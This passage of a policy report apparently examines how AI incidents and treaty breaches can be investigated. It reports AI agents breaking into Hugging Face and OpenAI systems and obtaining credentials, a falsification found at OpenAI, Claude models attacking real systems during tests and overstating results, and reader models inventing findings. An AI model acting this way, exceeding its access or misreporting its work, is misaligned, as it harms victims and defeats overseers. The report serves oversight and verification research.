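Many transcripts contained millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. The model overlooked a large amount of data in one analysis and invented differences between two collections of transcripts in another. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR noticed no lies but wrote that it could not rule them out,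 and it was less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

Hugging Face had used a different model for its own analysis, the open-weight GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Future investigators could give the same transcripts to models from several companies and read the passages on which the models disagree. This would catch mistakes that only one model makes, but not those that all of them make.

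### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics argued that the investigation was not independent because OpenAI had chosen the period, supplied the records and cut the text, and METR would need its goodwill to get access again. METR partly concedes this, writing that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and was conscious that it might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns influenced its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

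Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejects intellectual property as an excuse for denying outsiders access. In comments published by the institute, she points out that outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

In OpenAI's defence, it was not required to publish this much detail or to let in outside researchers, as Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes. When the investigators pointed out that their collection of transcripts was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a larger one. The investigation corrected the common belief that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get an answer key.

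METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents the day before it agreed on terms with OpenAI. It asked for broader access than it got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR requested.

| Access in METR's proposal | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Permission to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
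| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete ones for agents on the main message board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour were outside the agreed scope |

The critics are right about the terms, but the investigation still produced good evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, because the investigators could check the transcripts against the message board. The investigators could not establish what happened inside OpenAI afterwards. OpenAI reports that on 19 July agents took control of a group of its research machines and obtained credentials for several internal services. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but it had been hired to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

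OpenAI's report also contains less evidence than the one from Hugging Face, the victim. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the specific prompt it gave the agents. The report is almost entirely text, whereas Hugging Face published lines of code and evidence from its own systems.

A treaty could give inspectors better terms by setting them before an incident. For example, it could let inspectors choose the period the records cover and have a neutral reviewer decide whether each of the host's redactions protects a real secret.

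### When the developer is the main source

Outsiders have less evidence about the incidents that Anthropic disclosed between 30 July and 9 September 2026. In four cases, its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models access to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had acted recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but had not tried to hide what they did.

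Outsiders can check parts of this account. For example, one model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, which should have its own record of the upload. But the conclusion about concealment depends on transcripts that Anthropic holds. METR's experience suggests caution, since its investigators did not discover the successful falsification at OpenAI until their third visit.

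An earlier report by Anthropic had larger diplomatic implications. In November 2025 the company announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work. China denied the accusation. Security researchers complained that the report lacked technical indicators, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other companies could have looked for in their own logs.

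Anthropic was well placed to know what the attackers had asked Claude to do and how Claude had responded, but its records of Claude's activity might not show whom the attackers worked for. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attribution. A third government could not judge whether that confidence was justified without seeing the evidence behind it.

Even an authentic transcript might not show what the attackers achieved. Anthropic reported that Claude had sometimes overstated its findings and claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. An investigator who reads in a transcript that Claude stole a password still needs the victim's records to check whether it did.

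Publishing the indicators could have helped the attackers work out how Anthropic caught them. The company could have reduced that risk by instead giving the indicators to security agencies in several countries, which could then have said publicly whether they agreed. Confirmation from even two or three victims would also have helped, because Anthropic did not control their logs.

### What reporting laws require

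Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require incident reports, but the developer still writes them. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" if their general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The deadlines of two and fifteen days that Fortune (2026) attributes to Article 55 come from a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

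| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Main contents | Records and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Harm, chain of events, the model's role, the company's response and the causes, as far as known | The company keeps its documentation for at least five years, and under the Act the Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |
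| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model | No routine outside check |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Date, why the incident qualifies and a short description | No routine outside check |

These periods generally start when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's part in it. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July, nine days after the agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems. A developer with poor monitoring therefore gets a later deadline. To prevent this, a law could also require developers to monitor their tests and penalise them for missing obvious signs of an incident.

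The laws may not cover every serious incident either. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in would have to qualify in another way, for example as a model deceiving its developer and materially increasing the risk of a catastrophe. The EU Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model that led the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, is a commercial product, so lawyers could argue about whether the exemption applies.

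Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a company has met its deadline. In September, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported a separate incident involving a hijacked German wiki. It would not say when the report arrived, according to Fortune. Two members of the US Congress had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

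Keeping documentation for five years is useful only if the important evidence survives the first few days. OpenAI preserved the storage of the server it took offline on 5 July and files from the agents' outside account. But it also reinstalled the software on machines the agents had compromised, and Hugging Face rebuilt some of its own machines. Both companies had good reasons to remove the intruder quickly, but a clean-up can destroy evidence unless somebody makes a forensic copy first. A law could require that copy and also require the developer to send the regulator a hash of its transcripts with the first report.

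### The channel between Washington and Beijing

A national reporting law is of limited use when the developer and the victim are in rival countries. Schneier wrote that it would have been an international crisis if the model that attacked Hugging Face had come from a Chinese company. Five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's admission, which would have been long enough for an American official to accuse Beijing.

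The September 2026 agreement between the American and Chinese governments to set up an AI incident channel does not by itself settle what counts as an incident, which office must answer an alert, how soon it must answer, or whether the answer must include any records. The understanding on military decisions from their presidents' November talks does not do so either.

The experience of the United States and China suggests that having a way to communicate is not enough. In 2015 they agreed to respond promptly to requests for information about malicious cyber activity and to set up a hotline, but accusations of hacking continued. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

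The way Hugging Face and OpenAI connected their investigations could be turned into a procedure for handling alerts. Suppose State A finds an AI intruder in its systems and suspects that it came from State B:

1. A sends B the times of the intrusion and hashes of details such as stolen credentials, but holds some details back.
2. B acknowledges the alert within hours and orders its AI companies to preserve their records. It neither admits nor denies responsibility yet.
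3. The companies search their transcripts and logs for anything that produces the same hashes.
4. B reports by an agreed date whether it has found a match. If it has, it also sends hashes of any other credentials that it found in the same records.

A could send a hash of a long random credential to ask about it without revealing it, but hashing would not hide an IPv4 address, because a computer can quickly try all 4.3 billion or so possible addresses.

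A can use the details it holds back to test B's answer. Suppose the intruder stole ten credentials and A sends hashes of eight. If B's reply includes the hashes of the other two, B has very probably found the intruder's real records. B would have trouble producing those two hashes if it had simply picked a company to take the blame.

If A invented the intrusion, B should find no match. But B might also find no match because its search was poor or the intruder came from a third country. Suppose there is a 50% chance that B's system was responsible, and that if it was, B's search would find the evidence 80% of the time. If A trusts B to report honestly, a report of "no match" lowers the chance from 50% to 17%. If A thinks B would hide half of its matches, the same report lowers it only to 38%. "No match" would therefore be a reason to delay retaliation and keep investigating, but it would not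 clear B or prove that A had lied.

A government could also misuse the channel to gather intelligence, since the speed and accuracy of B's answers would reveal how closely B monitors its own companies. The two countries could limit the number of requests each year and restrict the first answer to "match" or "no match". For a serious dispute, they could appoint investigators both accept and give them access to both countries' records.

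In the grid case, State A's screen recording gives State B little to search for, but A's log lists connection times and addresses in B's data centre. B's companies could check these against their agents' transcripts and the data centre's network records. If an agent had removed the connections from its transcript, the network records might still contain them.

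## Standards of proof and the denial of genuine evidence

Suppose the network records at State B's data centre contain some of the connections that State A reported, and a third government now estimates a 70% chance that B's system broke into A's grid. Whether that government should accuse B depends on its standard of proof, the degree of certainty a body requires before it states a finding. A guilty host can try to prevent others from reaching that certainty by calling genuine evidence fake.

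### Standards in use

| Body | What it has to establish | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW team that identifies chemical attackers in Syria | Reasonable grounds to believe that a party was responsible | OPCW member states decide whether there was a violation |
| IAEA board | That the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material was diverted | The board can report the host to the UN Security Council |
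| International Court of Justice, for the gravest charges | The charge itself, by "fully conclusive" evidence | A binding judgment against a state |
| International Criminal Court | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | A prison sentence |

None of these bodies gives its standard as a percentage. According to OPCW (2023), "reasonable grounds" means a sufficient and reliable body of information. Guides for human rights investigators usually rank this standard below "more likely than not". A low standard is easier to defend when another body makes the final decision. The OPCW team establishes facts, but it cannot convict anyone or rule that a state has broken the Chemical Weapons Convention.

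The IAEA board can act without proof that a state has diverted nuclear material, so the state bears the risk of uncertainty. In June 2025 the board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failure to cooperate fully over undeclared material was itself a breach of its safeguards agreement.

The International Court of Justice demands much stronger proof for a grave charge, but it makes allowances when the accused state controls the evidence. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters killed more than 40 British sailors. The court held Albania responsible in 1949, inferring from circumstantial evidence that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. Britain could rely on such inferences because Albania controlled the territory. But the court rejected Britain's further charge that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help, because such a serious charge required more certainty.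 A state accusing the owner of a foreign data centre would have the same difficulty as Britain in getting direct proof.

Paul Nitze's test requires that a violation be detected in time to deny the violator the benefit of it, so it sets a deadline rather than a degree of certainty. If a hidden training run would exceed a treaty's cap in seven months, an investigation that takes a year to reach 99% certainty fails the test.

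### When to accuse

A simple rule connects the standard to the costs of being wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the host committed the breach, *F* the cost of a false accusation and *M* the cost of a missed breach. A government that accuses the host is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it stays silent, its expected cost is *pM*. Accusing is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which rearranges to:

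*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If a false accusation does four times as much harm as a missed breach, the threshold for accusing is 4/5, or 80%. At 70%, accusing B would have an expected harm of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, compared with 0.7 for staying silent, so the third government should not accuse B yet.

The same evidence can justify one response and not another. The table uses invented costs and starts from a 10% chance that the accusation is true, as in the earlier examples.

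| Response | Cost of acting wrongly, compared with wrongly holding back | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request an inspection | One quarter | 20% | 2.25 |
| Impose a reversible trade restriction | Equal | 50% | 9 |
| Accuse the host publicly | 4 times | 80% | 36 |
| Retaliate by force | 19 times | 95% | 171 |

An easily forged video with a likelihood ratio of 3 would therefore justify only a request for an inspection. The rule leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence. Waiting makes sense only if that evidence is likely to arrive before the harm occurs.

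Governments will also disagree about how much harm a false accusation would do. A's allies will say it does little, and B's allies will say it could start a war. Thresholds would be easier to agree on during treaty negotiations, because no party would yet know whether it would be the accuser or the accused.

### A concealed threshold in the nuclear test dispute

A government can lower its standard of proof without admitting it by biasing a measurement. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, using a formula based largely on explosions in Nevada. But the hot rock under Nevada weakens these waves more than the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan does, so the formula overestimated Soviet explosions. The Americans already knew about the problem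 from an 80-kiloton explosion they had set off in Alaska in 1965. The rock there also transmits waves well, and the Nevada formula put the explosion at 300 kilotons.

*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that in 1977 the scientific panel advising the US Air Force's monitoring centre agreed that the formula needed a correction. The panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. This made the US less likely to miss a breach but more likely to make a false accusation. Between 1981 and 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the full correction, a few tests still measured above the limit, but no more than random error would explain.

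In 1988 the director of the US arms control agency told Congress that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and called violations likely for that reason. That reasoning amounts to counting poor instruments as evidence against the country being measured. The same year, Soviet scientists visited Nevada to watch the Americans measure a US nuclear test with a cable buried close to the bomb, the method the US government preferred. The cable method gave 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit, while Soviet seismometers gave 140, but nobody seriously thought the United States had cheated.

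Paine worked for an environmental group that supported a complete test ban, so the article's account of American motives is partisan. Its point about the correction is better supported, because the Air Force's own panel had accepted that one was needed. Inspectors should report their best estimate with its margin of error, and any extra caution should be built into the threshold, where everyone can see it. The same applies to estimates of how much computing a data centre has done.

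### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the benefit a guilty party gains by calling genuine evidence fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. In the main experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a false claim that the report was misinformation. One version of the claim stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, and the other blamed political opponents.

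The table shows how much each claim raised support for the politician, compared with no response. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers varied.

| False claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Opponents are behind this | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

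In 2021, about 44% of participants who read about a scandal and saw no response from the politician said they would not support the politician. That share fell to between 32% and 34% among those who saw either of two responses falsely claiming that the story was misinformation. In another experiment, calling the story misinformation worked better than apologising and at least as well as denying it.

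Video seems to have been harder to deny than text, but the politicians' denials also differed. In the video condition they had to allege that somebody had made a deepfake, whereas in the text condition they only had to say the story was false. Attitudes may also have changed since then. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in its repeat less than two years later.

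A newer experiment did find a liar's dividend for video. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a German-language online study of 182 people, conducted at the beginning of 2024. Participants watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, they rated the two politicians 4.39 and 4.07 after the false claim, but 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

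Part of that gap may come from the damage done by the apology, which confirmed that the politician had done something wrong. The experiment had no group that saw no response. Grohmann and colleagues also estimated that only about a sixth of the effect came from people believing that the clip was manipulated.

A false denial can also fail. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a genuine leaked recording of him was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) classified 105 of the most-liked comments on his post and found that 91% expressed distrust and 2% believed him. People who comment on a politician's posts are not representative of the public. Many commenters also argued that AI could not yet imitate inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices, but that argument gets weaker as generators improve.

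None of these studies tested diplomats. A state accused of breaking a treaty may not need anyone to believe its denial if friendly governments only want an excuse to abstain. Denying genuine evidence is already common in war. CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon* notes that both sides in the Israel–Hamas conflict frequently dismissed real footage as fake.

### Requiring a reason

A bare denial is very weak evidence of innocence, because guilty and innocent hosts both deny accusations. If 95% of innocent hosts and 90% of guilty ones would deny an accusation, a denial lowers an 80% chance of guilt to about 79%. A specific objection can be much stronger evidence, since other people can check it.

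Dashti proposes a procedure for the International Criminal Court based on this difference. The party offering a file first gives basic evidence of its origin and authenticity. A party that calls the file synthetic must then give a concrete reason to doubt it, such as a missing original or a voice that does not match. If that party gives such a reason, the judges order a closer examination in proportion to how much the file matters. The accused never has to prove that the file is fake, so the prosecution keeps the burden of proof.

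This requires less of the objector than the draft American rule on deepfakes, which would require evidence of fabrication before the burden shifted. The lower requirement seems better for disputes between states, because an innocent host may lack access to the accuser's original file. It would also stop a guilty host from forcing a costly forensic examination of every file just by saying "deepfake".

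### Douma

On 7 April 2018, 43 people died in an apartment building in Douma, an opposition-held town near Damascus that government forces were trying to retake. Gas cylinders lay on the roof of that building and in a bedroom of another. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed three sites on 14 April, before OPCW inspectors had taken any samples in the town. Syria and Russia said that insurgents had staged the attack. Russia presented witnesses who denied that the attack had happened, including an 11-year-old boy, Hassan Diab. In *Now and Then*, Lucas (2026) introduces an interview with Diab and writes that Russia had forced him to lie.

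The OPCW's fact-finding mission reached Douma about two weeks after the attack. In March 2019 it reported "reasonable grounds" for concluding that chlorine had been used as a weapon (Inquirer, *Chemical weapons watchdog says chlorine was used in Douma attack*, 2019). Its mandate did not allow it to say who was responsible.

Two former OPCW inspectors disputed the investigation, and documents supporting their case leaked in 2019. Ian Henderson, an engineer, had concluded that someone had probably placed both cylinders by hand, not dropped them from an aircraft. If he was right, Syria's air force was not responsible. The mission's report did not mention his assessment, which led to claims that the OPCW had suppressed it for political reasons, according to the Middle East website Al-Bab (2019). A second inspector had complained in an internal email that a draft of the interim report misrepresented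 the facts. Leaked minutes also showed that toxicologists consulted in June 2018 had doubted that chlorine explained the victims' symptoms.

The OPCW replied that neither man had seen most of the evidence. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes Henderson, whom it calls Inspector A, as a helper who was never a member of the mission. He had not seen the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the work of three outside experts on the cylinders. He had also commissioned a university study without permission and given the professors confidential files. Inspector B never left the command post in Damascus, because he had not completed his field training. He agreed in writing to the published interim report and left the organisation in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis.

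Inspector B answered that something had gone wrong inside the OPCW and that he was not pushing a personal view, according to Sputnik International (2020), a Russian state outlet. The OPCW's inquiry could not settle that disagreement because the inquiry was about breaches of confidentiality. It gave good reasons for treating the dissent as incomplete, but an inspector who broke confidentiality rules could still be right about physical evidence such as a hole in a roof. The OPCW also appointed the investigators and put its own deputy director-general in charge, so critics had some reason to doubt the inquiry's independence.

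In January 2023, the OPCW team responsible for identifying attackers reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter from Dumayr airbase had dropped both cylinders between 7:10 and 7:40 p.m. The team had assessed 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples, arranged trial drops of cylinders, simulated their flight and modelled how the gas spread. The first cylinder burst on the roof and quickly filled the building with very high concentrations of chlorine, which could explain why people died sooner than doctors would usually expect. The second only partly ruptured, in an apartment where nobody was living.

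The team also investigated the staging theories that Syria and other states had suggested, but could not obtain any concrete information to support them. Syria refused to let the team visit the sites, so it relied on what the earlier mission had collected and on other sources. Even so, the attribution seems well supported. To stage the scene, someone would have had to kill 43 people with chlorine, or bring their bodies there, and carry heavy cylinders up damaged buildings during an offensive. The evidence might still not be enough to convict a particular person. In *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, Abdulghany (2026) argues that Syrian prosecutors should not charge any detainee without identifying a specific incident and evidence.

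### What the dispute did to the OPCW

OPCW members had usually decided by consensus. In June 2018, after Douma and the poisoning in Salisbury, they voted 82 to 24 to give the organisation a new power to identify attackers, with Russia, China and Syria opposed. That power also made the OPCW a target for any state it might name.

The mission's report appeared almost eleven months after the attack, and others published their own accounts in the meantime. In a study of Russian disinformation about arms control, the Washington research institute CSIS cites a count of 487,000 posts about Douma between 10 and 16 April 2018. Supporters of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, wrote six of the ten most widely shared. The leaks then brought claims of a cover-up into mainstream media. Open-source investigators had published a timeline and a likely helicopter route long before the OPCW could publish its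 findings, which gave governments something to cite while they waited.

The OPCW might have limited the damage by publishing Henderson's assessment alongside the outside experts' reasons for disagreeing with it. Its director-general, Fernando Arias, said that individuals in any thorough inquiry express subjective views, according to The New Arab's *In face of whistleblower claims, chemical watchdog defends Syria attack report*. That is true, but readers who first learn of such a view from a leak will wonder why the OPCW didn't publish it.

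The organisation still had enough authority to punish Syria. In 2021 its members suspended Syria's voting rights over repeated chemical attacks, the first such penalty for any member. They restored the rights in July 2026, after Assad had fallen and the new government had opened undeclared weapons sites to inspectors. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that the sites contained dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. These finds show that Assad's government had lied about its stockpile, but they are weaker evidence about Douma, where the weapon was an industrial gas cylinder.

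### Accusers who fabricate

A state that forges evidence, or secretly spreads fakes about its rivals, makes its own true accusations harder to believe. Suppose an accusation has a 50% chance of being true, and that a truthful accuser has a convincing file of evidence 90% of the time. If an accuser with a clean record would produce such a file for 10% of false accusations, the file raises the chance to 90%. If an accuser known for forgery would do so for 40% of false accusations, the same file raises it only to 69%. A third government that requires 80% confidence would support the first accuser but not the second.

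The Dutch judges in the MH17 case discounted Russian evidence for this reason, but democracies can damage their credibility too. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake social media accounts to discredit a Chinese Covid vaccine in the Philippines. Byman and colleagues recommended that before a government uses a deepfake, several agencies should weigh the benefit against harms such as lost trust. A government that expects to rely on digital evidence in treaty disputes should probably give the loss of trust more weight than an intelligence agency would on its own.

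### Evidence that the accuser won't show

A government that bases an accusation on secret intelligence is asking other governments to trust it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States announced that Russia had broken the treaty, but withheld the details to protect its sources. Russia denied the missile existed until Washington published the missile's name, then said its range was legal. CSIS notes that Russia repeatedly treated the lack of published proof as evidence of compliance.

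The director of US national intelligence did not explain the charge publicly until November 2018, more than four years after it. He said Russia had tested the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then at shorter range from a mobile one, and that the two kinds of test together gave it a banned weapon. The treaty ended eight months later. An earlier explanation would have given other governments a specific claim to examine, though it might not have saved the treaty.

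CSIS recommends faster declassification where this would not harm national security. Under an AI treaty, intelligence that must stay secret could still prompt an inspection. If State A's spies learned of a forbidden training run by breaking into State B's network, A could ask inspectors to visit a specific data hall and count its chips. The inspectors' findings would not depend on the spies' intelligence. This works only if the treaty lets a state request a visit without disclosing all its reasons, and if the chips are still there when the inspectors arrive.

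### Remedies

Panels with members from rival states can make a finding more credible, because partisan members have a reason to object to weak findings. Suppose the probability of a breach is 50%, and an expert from the host's closest ally would sign a finding of guilt in half of the cases where a breach occurred and in 1% of the cases where none did. The expert's signature would raise the probability of a breach to 98%, while a refusal to sign would lower it only to 34%. Panels should therefore publish each member's conclusions and reasons. A unanimity rule would let a single loyal member block any finding.

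Rivals can still shut down the panel. Experts from the United States, China, Russia and other countries monitored sanctions on North Korea for the UN Security Council for nearly fifteen years, until Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate in March 2024. An AI treaty could avoid this by keeping its panel in place unless a large majority voted to end it.

Parties can also agree in advance on what counts as evidence. Kerr, in *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment*, argues for shared records of stockpiles and facilities, and for agreed ways of measuring and interpreting them. The test ban treaty's protocol required each side to give the other the true size of two explosions from each distinct test area, which would have made the disputed correction much easier to settle. But the exchange depended on ratification and did not take place until June 1988, more than twelve years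 after the limit took effect. Before the limits in an AI treaty begin, parties could run a few training jobs of known size in each other's data centres and agree on log formats and clocks. A forger can follow an agreed format too, so these steps would mainly prevent honest disputes and excuses.

Penalties for refusing access avoid the need to prove the underlying breach, because a refusal is usually obvious. In the genocide case against Serbia that the International Court of Justice decided in 2007, Serbia had blacked out parts of its defence council's records. The court did not order Serbia to produce full copies, though one dissenting judge argued that it should have. Syria also kept the OPCW team out of Douma despite two separate legal duties to cooperate.

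The size of the penalty matters. Suppose a host would lose 100 if a breach were proven, and inspectors would find a real breach 60% of the time. A guilty host then expects to lose 60 by letting them in, while an innocent host worried about its secrets might lose 20.

| Penalty for refusal | Innocent host | Guilty host |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 40 | Admits inspectors | Refuses |
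| 70 | Admits inspectors | Admits inspectors |

If the penalty for refusing inspection is 10, a refusal is no evidence of guilt. At 40 it is strong evidence, and at 70 the inspectors get in. Managed access helps by reducing what an innocent host stands to lose. But a host that expects its enemies to bomb whatever inspectors find may refuse at any of these penalties, as Iran's case suggests, so the treaty would need an exception for sites under attack or credible threat of attack. The treaty should also restore a host's rights once the host admits the inspectors, as the OPCW did for Syria.

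An accuser could abuse such a rule by inventing incidents to get inspectors into a rival's data centres, so the duty to give access should apply to accusers as well. If State A will not hand over the router that supposedly recorded the attack, it should lose the right to demand State B's disks.
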